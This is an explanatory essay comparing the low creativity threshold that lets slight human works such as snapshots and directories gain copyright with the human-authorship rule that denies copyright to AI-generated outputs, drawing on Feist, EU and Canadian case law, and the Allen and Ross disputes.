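# Why copyright protects slight human works but not AI outputs, and whether one threshold should apply to both

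## Two questions copyright asks of every work

Copyright gives the author of a text, picture, piece of music or other creative work a set of exclusive rights over it. In the United States, it normally covers a quick phone snapshot taken with little thought. It normally does not cover a picture that a generative AI system (software that produces text, images, sound or video on request) makes from a user's written instructions, even when the user has rewritten them hundreds of times.

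Jason Allen's *Theatre D'Opera Spatial* is a much-discussed example. In 2022 Allen entered instructions into the image generator Midjourney at least 624 times, picked one result, retouched it in Photoshop and enlarged it. The finished picture won a state art competition, and Allen applied to register it. The U.S. Copyright Office refused because he would not exclude the part that Midjourney had generated. These details come from the Office's brief in Allen's lawsuit over the refusal, *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). The brief gives only one side's account, though the figure of 624 is Allen's own.

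US law tests separately how much creativity a work shows and whether that creativity came from a person. A snapshot shows little creativity, but enough, and a person supplied it. Allen very probably made more decisions about his picture than most people make about a snapshot, and nobody in the lawsuit denies that the picture shows enough creativity. The parties disagree about whether a person supplied it.

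### What copyright gives, and to whom

Only the copyright owner may copy the work, adapt it, distribute copies, and perform or display it in public, or license others to do these things. *Copyright Basics*, an introductory circular from the U.S. Copyright Office, lists these rights and gives the usual term as the author's life plus seventy years. If someone photographs a dog at age thirty and dies at eighty, the photograph stays under copyright for 120 years. During that time, a calendar company generally needs permission to print it, though exceptions such as fair use allow some unlicensed copying.

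Copyright law uses a few words more narrowly than ordinary speech does. The *work* is the picture or text itself, not the object that carries it, so a person who buys a print does not also buy the copyright. The *author* is generally the person who turns an idea into a definite form. When employees create something as part of their regular duties, the law counts the employer as the author, even though people created it. *Fixation* means capturing the work in a form stable enough for others to see, hear or copy it for more than a moment. A phone does this when it saves the photograph. An improvised speech that nobody writes down or records is not fixed, so it has no federal copyright.

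The *public domain* is everything that copyright doesn't cover, because the term has expired or the material never qualified. Anyone may use it without payment or permission. Material that an AI system generated on its own is also in the public domain, so the person who requested it has no more right to it than anyone else. "In most scenarios, nobody owns the final product," the Fordham law professor Joseph Fishman told Williamson (2026) in *AI and Copyright*.

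Even when a work clearly qualifies, copyright protects only its *expression*, meaning the particular words, shapes or sounds in which the author put an idea. Anyone may use the idea itself and any facts in the work. Other writers could take the bare historical facts from President Gerald Ford's memoirs, for example, but they could not copy his descriptions of public figures. *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc.* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court's leading decision on how much creativity a work needs, uses this example and treats the result as the purpose of the system, in which authors keep their expression and everyone else can build on the information. The distinction matters in the AI dispute because the Copyright Office's position is that written instructions to a machine supply ideas and the machine supplies the expression.

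Copyright also protects only against copying. Suppose two poets, each unaware of the other, write the same poem. The U.S. Supreme Court used this example to explain that both poems are original and both poets hold a copyright. Neither poet can stop the other, because neither copied. The owner of a snapshot of a bridge likewise has no claim against the next tourist who stands on the same spot and takes nearly the same picture. A patent owner, by contrast, can generally stop someone who arrived at the same invention alone.

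Someone who copies a work unknowingly has still not created independently. In Fishman's example, a business uses AI to make a jingle that turns out to be substantially similar to an existing song. The business could be liable even if nobody there realized that the system had reproduced protected material, although good faith might reduce the damages.

### What registration adds

Copyright begins automatically when an author fixes an original work, so holiday photographs are protected even though almost nobody registers them. Registration matters mainly in lawsuits. For works of US origin, the owner needs a registration, or a refusal, before filing an infringement suit. If the owner registered before publication or within five years after it, the court presumes that the copyright is valid and that the facts on the certificate are true. An owner who registers before the infringement begins,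 or within three months of publication, is also eligible for attorneys' fees and for statutory damages, which a court can award without proof of actual loss.

When the Copyright Office refuses an application, it rejects the claim as the applicant made it but does not take a copyright away. Any expression Allen personally added to the picture belonged to Allen from the moment of fixation, if it was creative enough. After a refusal, the applicant loses the presumption of validity and has to persuade a judge instead.

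The agency examines about half a million applications a year and relies largely on what applicants tell it. It therefore requires a *disclaimer*, a brief statement excluding any substantial material that the applicant did not author. The rule predates generative AI, and a publisher who adds an introduction and illustrations to a public-domain novel must also disclaim the novel. The examiner told Allen that the retouching showed "new creative authorship" and that the agency would consider a registration limited to it. Allen wanted to register the whole picture, so the agency refused registration.

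### From a prompt to a picture

A *prompt* is the instruction a user gives a generative AI system, usually in words, and the *AI output* is what the system returns. Image generators like Midjourney start from random visual noise, like the static on an untuned television, rather than from a stored picture. A neural network that has learned from a very large collection of images how to turn noise into pictures removes the noise in small steps, and the prompt guides each step toward images that match its words. The result depends on the prompt, the training and the initial noise. In Allen's case, the U.S. Copyright Office concluded that outside forces such as the training data and the noise had determined most of the expressive elements.

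The prompt "celadon owl pitcher" shows how much room this leaves. Midjourney's documentation showed twelve images generated from those three words. All twelve are green ceramic pitchers in the shape of an owl, but they differ in form, shade of green, eye color and nearly everything else a viewer would notice. Longer prompts narrow the range of outputs but still leave details unspecified. The Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report* says that the Copyright Office tested a prompt for a cat in a robe. The output contained the elements named in the prompt, along with a breed, pose and facial expression that the prompt did not specify, and a stray human hand. Text generators fill gaps in a similar way. A user who asks for a poem about copyright law in Shakespeare's style has not chosen the rhymes or the words in any line.

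Users can avoid some of the unpredictability. Skadden's *Copyright Office Publishes Report on Copyrightability of AI-Generated Materials* (2025) notes that certain systems let them set a "seed", a value that makes outputs more consistent from one prompt to the next. In an image generator, the seed usually fixes the starting noise. That makes a result easier to repeat, but the user still does not decide how the system turns that noise into an image.

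Allen's 624 attempts may not have built on one another, either. Midjourney returned four candidate images for each prompt, and Allen could ask for variations on one he liked, but the Copyright Office says the record contains no evidence that the first 623 prompts influenced how the system handled the last one. The agency's lawyers added that the case does not concern systems released from early 2025 onward, which let a user revise an existing image by describing the changes in plain English. Users of those systems have a different argument for copyright, and possibly a better one.

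### Is there enough creativity, and is it a person's?

The U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights* protects "original works of authorship", and the two tests roughly correspond to the two halves of that phrase. *Originality* means that the author created the work rather than copying it, and that the work shows at least a little creativity. This report calls that small amount *minimal creativity*. The Supreme Court described the required level in 1991 as "extremely low". *Human authorship* is the separate requirement that the expression come from a human being.

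The two questions require different evidence. An examiner can usually judge minimal creativity by looking at the work. Human authorship depends on how the work was made, which may not be apparent from the work itself. Allen's application did not mention AI, and the agency found out only after the picture had attracted national press coverage. It then asked for the prompts, but Allen declined and offered a general description instead.

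Much of the public confusion comes from answering one question with evidence about the other. Allen's lawyers argued at length that the creativity standard is low and that a prize-winning picture must meet it. The U.S. Copyright Office replied that it had never found the picture insufficiently creative. In its view, Allen could be entirely right about that and still not be the author of what Midjourney generated.

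Crossing the two questions gives four cases:

| | A person supplied the expression | A machine supplied the expression |
|---|---|---|
| **Enough creativity** | A casual phone snapshot: normally copyright | An elaborate image from prompts alone: no copyright, in the Copyright Office's view |
| **Too little creativity** | An alphabetical phone directory: no copyright | An AI-generated alphabetical list of a town's plumbers: no copyright |

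Three of these cells are fairly settled. The dispute is over the top right one, and even that is partly settled. Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office’s Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, which left standing a ruling that an AI system cannot itself be an author. Whether the person who wrote the prompts can be an author remains open. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concluded that prompts alone do not give enough control, but tied this to "current generally available technology". Allen's challenge to that position was still before the courts in October 2026.

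The table also oversimplifies, since many works belong in more than one column. A person may write the text of a comic book and generate the pictures with AI, or paint over part of an AI output. The agency then looks for the part that a person determined. By January 2026 it had registered thousands of works that people had created using AI.

Effort does not earn copyright in the United States, though comparisons between snapshots and AI images often assume it does. Some American courts once applied a *labor standard* (also known as "sweat of the brow") that rewarded the work of gathering information, but the Supreme Court rejected it in 1991. Allen's 624 prompts therefore cannot by themselves justify copyright in his picture, and Skadden notes that the Copyright Office treated the argument from repeated prompting as a version of sweat of the brow. By the same rule, the ease of typing a prompt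 cannot count against an AI user. A snapshot takes less effort than most prompts, so if the photographer has a copyright and the prompter does not, the reason must be something other than effort.

Copyright protects most slight human works but not all of them, so the other assumption, that anything a human makes gets copyright, is wrong. A *slight work* here is one with little creative content, such as a short list or a plain photograph. The U.S. Copyright Office says that copyright does not protect titles, names, short phrases, slogans or mere listings of ingredients. An ordinary alphabetical phone directory isn't protected either, however many people worked on it. Courts protect a photograph to the extent that it reflects the photographer's own decisions about such things as position, background and lighting. Most snapshots contain a few decisions of that kind, so they are normally protected,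 though not always.

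## How little creativity a human work needs

The American test for minimal creativity comes from a dispute between two phone book publishers. Rural Telephone Service had a monopoly on telephone service in part of northwest Kansas, and state rules required it to publish a directory every year. Its white pages listed about 7,700 subscribers alphabetically, with their towns and numbers. Rural gave the book away and made its money from yellow-pages advertisements. Feist Publications did the same, but its directory covered 11 telephone service areas and had 46,878 white-pages listings. Feist offered to pay all 11 phone companies to use their listings. Only Rural refused, and a federal judge later found that it was trying to extend its telephone monopoly to yellow-pages advertising.

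Feist took the listings anyway. It removed several thousand from outside its area and hired people to check the remaining 4,935, who usually added a street address. But 1,309 entries in Feist's 1983 directory were identical to Rural's, including four fictitious ones Rural had planted to catch copiers. Rural sued, arguing that Feist's staff should have gone door to door or run their own telephone survey, and two lower courts ruled in its favor.

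The U.S. Supreme Court reversed in 1991 without a dissent, defining originality as independent creation plus "at least some minimal degree of creativity". The creativity requirement is very low, since "even a slight amount will suffice" and the creative spark may be "crude, humble or obvious". The work doesn't have to be new. A compiler may use an arrangement that others have already used, as long as the compiler did not copy it.

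### How the Court rejected the labor standard

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who wrote the opinion, started from the Constitution, which lets Congress protect the "Writings" of "Authors". The Court had held in two nineteenth-century cases that both words presuppose originality. In one of them, it defined an author as the person "to whom anything owes its origin", a definition that also matters for the human authorship test. A fact does not owe its origin to whoever reports it first. Census takers, for example, don't create the population figures they report.

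A person who gathers facts can still be the author of the choice of which facts to include and how to order them. A *compilation* is a work made by selecting and arranging existing material. Its copyright covers only the selection and arrangement. The U.S. Supreme Court called this protection "thin" because anyone can reuse all the facts in a competing work, as long as that work does not have the same selection and arrangement.

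Some American courts had protected directories for decades, which O'Connor traced to a misreading of the 1909 Copyright Act. The Act mentioned directories in a list of categories for registration forms, and some judges took this to mean that every directory qualified for copyright. They then justified the protection by the work the compiler had done. The classic statement dates from 1922, when a federal appeals court wrote that a man who walks through a town noting the residents' names, occupations and street numbers "acquires material of which he is the author". Under that rule, the next compiler had to repeat the walk. O'Connor objected mainly that this amounted to owning the facts. Congress had tried to end the confusion in 1976 by adding the word "original" to the statute and defining a compilation so that collecting things was not enough.

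Because the argument rests on the Constitution, Congress cannot restore the labor standard by amending the Copyright Act. The opinion leaves open the possibility that other law, such as unfair competition law, might sometimes protect the results of research.

Rural assigned the telephone numbers itself, so it is a little odd to say that it merely discovered them, and it invented the four fictitious subscribers. The Court did not address either point separately. Doing so probably would not have changed the result, since assigning numbers is hardly creative and four invented names are very little to base a claim on.

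### Why alphabetical order failed

Because facts can't be copyrighted, Rural could claim only its selection and arrangement of them. It had listed everyone who applied for telephone service, with the most basic information about each person. The Court found no creativity in that, and added that state regulators had arguably made the selection, since they required the directory.

Nobody disputed that Rural had put the names in alphabetical order itself, so the arrangement passed the first half of the originality test. It failed the second half because alphabetical order in a white-pages directory is, in the Court's words, "practically inevitable". The Court thought that if Rural's pages qualified, it was hard to see how any collection of facts could fail.

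A thoughtless snapshot can be protected when directory listings that took months to compile are not, because the photographer chooses, even if carelessly, from a huge number of possible pictures, while a publisher of white pages has only one order that readers will accept. The ruling made only the listings free to copy. Feist appeared to concede that Rural had a valid copyright in the directory as a whole, because it contained a foreword and original material in the yellow-pages advertisements.

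### One list of plumbers under four standards

Other countries have drawn the line differently. To see how, suppose someone spends three weeks phoning every plumber in a town, removes those who have retired, and publishes the rest alphabetically with their addresses and numbers. A rival copies the whole list the next day.

| Standard | What the compiler must show | Copyright in the list? |
|---|---|---|
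| Labor (older British law) | Their own work, without copying | Yes |
| Minimal creativity (United States) | A slightly creative selection or arrangement | No |
| Skill and judgment (Canada) | Use of knowledge and discernment that is more than mechanical | Probably not |
| Own intellectual creation (European Union) | Free and creative choices that reflect their personality | No, though a separate database right may apply |

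British courts used to ask whether the author had applied their own skill, judgment and labour, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *A critical decision* (2026). In *Kelly v. Morris*, an 1866 case about a London directory, the judge held that a rival had to gather the information afresh. The plumbers' compiler would have won on the same reasoning. That test no longer applies even in Britain, where the Court of Appeal confirmed in 2023 that courts must use the European one.

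The Supreme Court of Canada sought a middle position in *CCH Canadian Ltd. v. Law Society of Upper Canada* (2004), in which three legal publishers had sued over a law library's photocopying service. The publishers claimed copyright in eleven works. The trial judge required intellect and creativity and found that only three qualified. The Federal Court of Appeal applied the labor standard and protected the other eight as well. The Supreme Court required "skill and judgment", meaning the use of knowledge or practiced ability together with a capacity to weigh options. It held that the work involved is too trivial if it amounts to "a purely mechanical exercise", such as changing a text's font.

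Under that test, the publishers still had copyright in their headnotes (the summaries printed above a judgment), a case summary, a topical index of tax cases, and the reported decisions as a package. They had no copyright in the judges' reasons alone, because they had only corrected some spelling and added details such as dates and lawyers' names. An alphabetical list of every working plumber seems closer to those minor changes than to the index, whose author had to decide which cases mattered. A list of the town's twelve most reliable plumbers would have a better chance of protection, because its author would also have to decide what to include.

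The Canadian court said it rejected a creativity requirement because creativity implies novelty or non-obviousness, as in patent law. But the American test, set out in *Feist*, expressly does not require novelty, so the court was rejecting a stricter rule than the American one. The legal scholars Judge and Gervais say the major legal systems tend to converge on something like the American "modicum of creativity", though some countries set a somewhat higher threshold and others use different words. That seems right for Canada, since it is hard to think of a work that would pass either the Canadian or the American test and clearly fail the other.

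India's Supreme Court adopted a similar standard in *Eastern Book Company v. D.B. Modak* (2007), which was also about law reports. A publisher sued rivals who had put its edited versions of court judgments on CD-ROM. The court rejected the labor standard and required skill and judgment with at least a minimum of creativity. Dividing a judgment into numbered paragraphs and marking which judges had agreed or dissented met this standard because an editor needed legal understanding to do it, but correcting the text and adding citations did not. The plumbers' list would presumably fail in India too, but the standard there is plainly not high.

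### What the European Union asks for

The European test comes from rulings by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts. In *Infopaq* (2009), a dispute over a Danish press-clipping service, the court held that a work must be its author's own intellectual creation. An extract as short as eleven words could meet that test, because a writer can be original in choosing, ordering and combining words.

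*Painer* (2011) applied the test to an ordinary portrait. Eva-Maria Painer, an Austrian photographer who worked in nurseries, had photographed Natascha Kampusch before her kidnapping in 1998 at age ten. When Kampusch escaped in 2006, newspapers had no recent picture of her. Several printed Painer's old portraits without crediting her, along with a computer-aged version. An Austrian court asked whether such a portrait, which leaves the photographer so little freedom, should get weaker protection or none.

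In *Painer*, the CJEU found that portrait photographers have more creative freedom than the question before it assumed. Berbec (2025), in *Intent, control and creative freedom in AI-Supported Output*, lists the choices the court identified: the background, pose and lighting beforehand, the framing and angle while shooting, and the developing technique or software afterward. A portrait that shows such choices gets protection no weaker than any other work's. Hugenholtz (2024), in *Copyright and the Expression Engine*, calls *Painer* the landmark case on "run-of-the-mill photography". Scholars still disagree, however, about simple point-and-shoot pictures.

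A year later, in *Football Dataco*, the CJEU ruled on fixture lists that the organizers of the English and Scottish football leagues had put a lot of labor and skill into making. It held that this work could not justify copyright unless it showed up as originality in the selection or arrangement of the data. The plumbers' list therefore does not qualify for copyright. Its compiler might still have the EU's separate database right, which lasts fifteen years and protects substantial investment in obtaining or checking data, but three weeks of phone calls may not be substantial enough.

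The CJEU restated its originality test in December 2025, in two joined cases about furniture. A Swedish firm complained that the retailer Mio was selling tables much like its own, and a Swiss firm made a similar complaint against the retailer konektra over a modular shelving system. According to the CJEU's press release, *Copyright protection for utilitarian objects is subject to the same requirements* (2025), useful objects face the same test as other works. A work must reflect its author's personality through free and creative choices. Choices dictated by technical constraints do not count, nor do free choices that fail to give the object a "unique appearance" bearing the author's imprint. A court also cannot presume that a free choice was creative and must identify the creative choices in the object, as IPPT's *CJEU about the originality, concept of work and copyright infringement* (2025)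 summarizes the ruling.

On paper, the European test requires more than *Feist* does, because a court must identify particular choices that reflect the author's personality, not just a creative spark. Wolters Kluwer's *Reconstructing the Author, Not Re-Privatising the Text* nevertheless argues that the test, though rather subjective, does not imply a high threshold, and two rulings from 2026 support that view.

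The first, in March, concerned a Romanian professor's scholarly reconstruction of an eighteenth-century Latin manuscript. The CJEU held that such an edition can qualify for copyright, even though the professor was trying to recover another man's words. Choices of grammar and vocabulary may be technical, but the edition's structure and its arrangement of text and notes might be creative. The IPKat, a blog on intellectual property law, was unconvinced and would treat the reconstruction itself as technical work.

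The second ruling came in September and concerned a Facebook post in which a teacher told her pupils' parents that she did not want gifts. A newspaper's website had reprinted the whole post. The CJEU held that such a post can be a work and that its length is normally irrelevant, according to *Social media posts can be copyright-protected works* (Managing IP, 2026), an article by the teacher's own lawyers. *Romanian law undermines copyright rules on social media posts* (Lauwereys, 2026) independently reports the same outcome. The Romanian court still has to decide the case, but the CJEU indicated that the post appeared to qualify. Any real gap between the European and American tests probably matters only for very plain works.

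### Are there good reasons for so low a bar?

The oldest reason for requiring so little creativity is that judges should not rate art. It comes from *Bleistein v. Donaldson Lithographing Co.*, a 1903 U.S. Supreme Court decision. A printing company had copied three circus posters, which showed a ballet, a family of trick cyclists, and performers whitened to look like statues. The lower courts had denied protection because the posters were only advertisements.

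Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes disagreed. It would be "a dangerous undertaking", he wrote, for people trained only in law to judge the worth of pictures. They would miss some works of genius, as early viewers might have missed Goya's etchings or Manet's paintings, and they would look down on pictures that pleased a less educated public. He also thought that a person's individuality shows even in handwriting, so that the humblest picture contains something that is "one man's alone". (Holmes remarked in passing that directories could have copyright despite having even less originality. *Feist* later confined that to directories with an original selection or arrangement.)

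Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented because the Constitution allows copyright to promote progress, and he could not see how a mere circus advertisement did so. His objection looks weaker today, since it would deny protection to a great deal of good commercial design. A better objection is that Holmes's argument is about quality, whereas minimal creativity is about quantity. A court could require many creative choices without judging whether any of them was good.

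In practice, though, it is hard to judge creativity without also judging merit. To decide that a choice was creative rather than routine, a judge needs some sense of what is routine in that art. Courts still risk judging merit, as one of the Romanian courts that first heard the teacher's case did when it rejected her claim essentially because the post lacked an artistic dimension. Holmes's argument strongly supports ignoring merit and, less strongly, keeping the bar low.

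A low threshold is also easy to administer. Copyright arises without any examination, so people have to work out for themselves whether a work has it. If nearly everything passes, they can usually assume that it does, and courts can go straight to whether there was copying. The Canadian litigation shows how uncertainty about originality can prolong a dispute. The publishers sued in 1993, and judges disagreed until 2004 about whether headnotes were original, although the case raised other issues too.

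But a low bar shifts some of the burden to other people. Anyone who wants to reuse an old snapshot or a short post has to find its owner, or rely on an exception, for as long as the copyright lasts, even if the author never cared about protecting it. The Supreme Court of Canada objected to the labor standard on related grounds, saying it favored authors at the expense of the public domain that later creators draw on. That objection applies, less strongly, to any low bar. Being easy to apply also can't justify a particular bar, because a rule that protected everything would be even easier to apply.

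Defenders of the low bar can answer that slight works get only narrow rights. Under the thin protection described in *Feist*, the less an author contributed, the less others have to avoid copying. If that limit works in practice, protecting a slight work does little harm.

The argument does not hold in that form under European law. Diaconiță (2026), in *Originality in Thin Spaces*, argues that under the EU threshold a work either has copyright or doesn't, with no second-rank copyright for works made under tight constraints. *Painer* supports this reading, as does the furniture judgment, which made the degree of originality irrelevant to infringement. The practical difference is smaller than it sounds, because even in Europe an owner can complain only about the copying of creative elements, and a slight work has few of them. Any copyright in the Latin manuscript would cover only the professor's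 original contributions, not the prince's text.

The bigger weakness is that narrow rights help only people who want to rework something. Someone who copies an entire snapshot takes everything original in it, however little, and people normally want to copy the whole snapshot. The newspaper that used the teacher's post reprinted every word. A thin copyright is about as strong as a thick one against that kind of use, and it lasts just as long. Narrowness is a good defense of copyright in compilations, where a competitor can take the facts and rearrange them, but a much weaker defense of copyright in photographs and short texts.

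The remaining reason is that independent creators stay free to make similar works. In the example of the two tourists at the bridge, protecting the first picture does not restrict the second tourist. The CJEU relied on a similar idea in the furniture cases when it said that the mere possibility that someone else could create a similar object is no reason to refuse protection.

This freedom helps less when the later person needs the earlier work. The labor standard also allowed independent creation, and *Feist* treated the resulting duplication of research as waste. The problem is milder with expression, since a photographer rarely needs someone else's snapshot to take their own. It can still be difficult to prove whether someone copied. Slight works resemble each other by accident more often than elaborate ones do, so a close match is weaker evidence of copying, though it may be enough to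 start an expensive lawsuit. Rural had clear evidence because it had planted four fictitious listings in its directory. The owner of a bridge photograph has no such evidence, and the second tourist may have little besides their own word to show that they never saw the first picture.

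## Directories, lists, short phrases and plain photographs

Most lists involve more choice than Rural's white pages. Somebody has usually decided what to leave out, how to group the rest or what to call it. A court then has to ask whether that decision was creative and whether the claimant made it. A compiler who passes both tests can still lose if the rival copied something other than that decision.

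### Business directories

The federal appeals court in New York heard one of the first such cases within months of *Feist*. Key Publications sold a yellow-pages directory for the city's Chinese American community. According to Holley, in *Key Publications, Inc. v. Chinatown Today Publishing Enterprises*, Ms. Wang assembled it by collecting business cards from firms she thought belonged there and sorting them into more than 260 categories. The court found enough creativity in both the selection and the sorting. Wang had left out businesses she expected to close soon, and her heading for bean curd and bean sprout shops was not standard in the trade.

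Key still lost because the rival publisher, though it may well have copied many entries, had not taken Wang's selection as a whole or her scheme of categories. The rival directory had about 2,000 listings, compared with Key's 9,000. Most of the 2,000 also appeared in Key's book, but the rival sorted them under 28 headings, nearly all different from Key's.

BellSouth lost a similar case in Miami for a different reason. Donnelley Information Publishing wanted to sell advertisements for a competing yellow pages, so it marked up BellSouth's 1984 directory with codes for each firm's trade and the size of its advertisement. A data-entry company typed in every name, address and number, and Donnelley printed the results as sales leads. Some of BellSouth's mistakes turned up in Donnelley's directory. Donnelley conceded that BellSouth's directory as a whole had a valid copyright, but still won before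 the full Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama.

Birch (1993), in *Bellsouth Advertising & Publishing Corporation v. Donnelley Information Publishing, Inc*, examined each of the publisher's choices. BellSouth had set a geographic area and a closing date, but every directory needs those, including Rural's. BellSouth's sales staff had decided which customers to visit and how many free listings to offer. Birch classed these as techniques for discovering facts, and wrote that copyright does not protect "the resourceful, efficient, or creative collector". So a clever method of gathering material doesn't earn copyright any more than a laborious one does. Headings such as "Attorneys" and "Banks" were obvious, and the advertisers chose which ones to appear under.

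BellSouth had also listed the trades alphabetically, and the businesses alphabetically under each trade. Here the court relied partly on the doctrine of *merger*, under which copyright does not cover an expression when an idea can be expressed in so few ways that owning the expression would amount to owning the idea. The trial judge had suggested that BellSouth could have ranked businesses by how long they had been listed. Birch answered that the usual order is not original just because someone can imagine a less useful one.

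That reasoning is slightly at odds with *Feist*, which does not require novelty. The best reading is probably that a completely typical choice is evidence that nobody was really choosing. One judge dissented, fearing that directory publishing would become a race to copy a competitor's book.

In *Warren Publishing Inc v. Microdos Data Corp*, another opinion by Birch, the same court later ruled against the publisher of a cable television factbook. The publisher claimed copyright in its system for selecting the communities under which it listed the data. When one cable system served several towns, the factbook put the details under the main town. But the cable operators, not the publisher, had largely decided which town was the main one.

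### Prices, procedure codes and part numbers

In some disputes the compiler claims copyright in the entries themselves. CDN published wholesale price guides for collectible coins. Kenneth Kapes, a coin dealer, ran a website of retail prices, which he calculated from CDN's wholesale prices with a computer program. In *CDN v. Kapes* (1999), both sides agreed that the arrangement was not at issue, so the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, had to decide whether CDN's prices were original.

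The court held that CDN's coin prices were original enough for copyright. CDN's editors looked at advertisements, auction results and dealers' offers, discarded figures that seemed wrong, and estimated a price for each coin in each condition. Another team would have reached somewhat different numbers. The prices were therefore CDN's own creations, whereas a subscriber's town is a fact that anyone can look up.

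Still, "$40" is a very short expression, and other courts have been more cautious. In 2007 the Second Circuit refused to protect the daily settlement prices that the New York Mercantile Exchange set for futures contracts. It doubted that the prices were original, and held that merger would defeat the claim anyway, since there is hardly any other way to state a price.

The American Dental Association did better with its code of dental procedures, which gives each treatment a five-digit number and a short description. Delta Dental, an association of insurers, published its own version with most of the same numbers and descriptions. In *American Dental Association v. Delta Dental* (1997), Judge Frank Easterbrook held for the Seventh Circuit that a classification like this is original. He noted that the association could have worded its entry for "guided tissue regeneration" differently, given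 it a four- or six-digit number, or put it in another series. He added that dentists were free to use the code on their forms.

Southco, a fastener maker, lost a claim that looks similar. Its nine-digit part numbers described its screws, with certain digits indicating features such as thread size and finish. Kanebridge sold a competitor's cheaper screws and printed Southco's numbers in charts that showed customers which products were equivalent. In *Southco v. Kanebridge* (2004), the full Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the numbers had no copyright. Southco had made choices when it designed the numbering system, but it did not claim copyright in the system, which allowed only one correct number for each screw.

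The dental and hardware decisions are hard to reconcile completely, since dental codes also follow a system. The main difference is that the dental association claimed the classification it had worked out, including the descriptions, while Southco claimed only the results of employees applying its rules. On Southco's facts, a person could design a process creatively and still have no copyright in its output.

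### Names, short phrases and recipes

The Copyright Office excludes names, titles, slogans and other short phrases from protection, even when they are new or clever, so two novels can share a title. The exclusion also gave the Third Circuit a second reason to deny copyright to Southco's part numbers, which are shorter than most titles. A company that wants to protect its slogan has to rely on trademark law, which mainly prevents others from confusing customers.

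The short-phrase rule has no fixed word count. In 2011 a federal court in California denied protection to a 23-word question that a lawyer had posted to a mailing list, asking whether anyone had had trouble with an accounting firm's billing. A poem of the same length would probably be protected, because a poet has far more freedom than someone asking a practical question. The rule is best understood as a shortcut, since a few words rarely leave room for a creative choice. The EU has no such rule, and an eleven-word extract can be protected there.

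A recipe combines a list with instructions. The ingredients are facts about the dish, and the Copyright Act excludes procedures, so anyone may use the method. *Publications International v. Meredith* (1996) concerned a book of fifty yogurt recipes made for the Dannon brand. The Seventh Circuit found that the individual recipes contained only ingredients and plain directions, and held that they had no copyright. It left open the possibility of copyright for recipes with added material. Anyone may republish the ingredients and steps of a family soup recipe in their own words, but the cook's story about learning to make it normally has copyright. A cookbook can also have copyright in its selection of recipes.

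### Photographs and scans

Snapshots qualify for copyright more easily than most short phrases because even a careless photographer makes many choices by pointing the camera. Abraham Zapruder, a dress manufacturer, filmed President Kennedy's assassination with a home movie camera in 1963. Although he had no idea what was about to happen, a federal judge in New York found the film original five years later, citing his choice of camera, color film, lens, time and filming position, which he had picked after trying several.

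Another New York judge, Lewis Kaplan, wrote in 2005 that a photograph can be original in how it renders the subject (through angle, light and exposure, for example), in its timing, or in the staging of the scene. Modern phones set the exposure and focus automatically, and most people stage very little. They still frame the picture and press the button at a particular moment, which is normally enough for copyright, and courts rarely ask how much thought went into it.

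Kaplan had ruled against copyright six years earlier in *Bridgeman Art Library v. Corel*. Bridgeman licensed color transparencies of public-domain paintings. Corel sold a CD-ROM with about 700 images of European masterpieces, and Bridgeman said that roughly 120 of them came from its transparencies. Photographing a painting well takes skill, since the lighting must be even and the colors exact. But Bridgeman aimed only for a faithful copy, and Kaplan held that a photograph that adds nothing to the painting isn't original.

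*Meshwerks v. Toyota* (2008) extended this reasoning to three dimensions. Toyota's advertising agency needed digital models of Toyota's cars. Meshwerks measured the cars with a jointed arm connected to a computer, then spent 80 to 100 hours per car correcting the result by hand. It said this manual work accounted for nearly 90 percent of the data points. Meshwerks sued when Toyota reused the models beyond what Meshwerks believed it had agreed to. In an opinion by Neil Gorsuch, now a Supreme Court justice, the Tenth Circuit found no copyright because the models were bare wire frames with no color, lighting or background, and everything visible in them came from Toyota's designers.

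The problem in both cases was that every technical decision served to keep the result the same as something another person had designed. Neither decision makes accuracy itself disqualifying, since news photographers aim for accuracy too. Someone who photographs a car on a road at dusk didn't design the car either, but did choose the angle and the light. *Bridgeman* is only a trial court's ruling, but the Tenth Circuit cited it with approval, and in 2019 the EU adopted much the same rule for reproductions of public-domain art. Some countries separately protect other plain photographs that fail the originality test. Germany, for instance, gives them a fifty-year right.

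### Are Westlaw's headnotes original?

A major recent American dispute over slight works concerns summaries of court rulings. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, each covering one point of law. The judges' opinions have no copyright. Ross Intelligence, a startup, was building an AI search engine that would answer lawyers' questions with passages from opinions. Thomson Reuters refused to license its content to a competitor, so Ross bought about 25,000 training memos from another company, whose lawyers had used Westlaw headnotes to write the questions in them. Thomson Reuters sued in 2020. The courts had to decide whether the headnotes have copyright and, if so, whether this was fair use.

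In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) describes guidelines for Westlaw's editors. Headnotes should be no longer than 800 characters where possible. They should generally follow the court's language but give enough context for a reader who doesn't have the opinion.

The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, first thought that originality depended on how much a headnote overlapped with the opinion, and in 2023 he left the question to a jury. Bibas (2025) changed his mind in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH and West Publishing Corp. v. ROSS Intelligence*, holding that every headnote is original, even one that quotes the opinion word for word. He compared the opinion to a block of marble and the editor to a sculptor, who creates something by choosing what to cut. He also rejected Ross's merger defense because a point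 of law can be expressed in many ways.

The marble comparison is weak for headnotes that copy an opinion word for word. A block of marble has no finished figure inside it, but the judge's sentence was already in the opinion, and the editor added only the view that it mattered. That view seems closer to an idea than to expression. The outcome did not depend on this point, however. Bibas compared the texts one by one and found infringement of 2,243 headnotes. Their wording closely matched the memo questions but did not match the opinions, so the editors had evidently written some of it themselves.

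Ross argued on appeal that a better headnote is less expressive, because creative wording would make it less accurate. Stanford Law School's *Juelsgaard Clinic Urges Court to Protect Innovation in Legal Search* (2025) supports this with an example. *Feist* quotes a law review article as saying that the originality requirement "is constitutionally mandated for all works". Westlaw's headnote reads: "Originality, for copyright purposes, is constitutionally mandated for all works." It is hard to see much creativity in that wording. Thomson Reuters (2025) answered that the Supreme Court had already held headnotes copyrightable. The Court did protect a law reporter's headnotes in *Callaghan v. Myers* (1888), but that was long before it spelled out the creativity requirement.

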